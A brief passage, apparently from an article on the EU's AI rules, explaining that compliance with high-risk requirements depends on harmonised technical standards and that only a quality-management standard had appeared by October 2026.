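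The practical details will depend largely on technical standards. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The rest were still in development.
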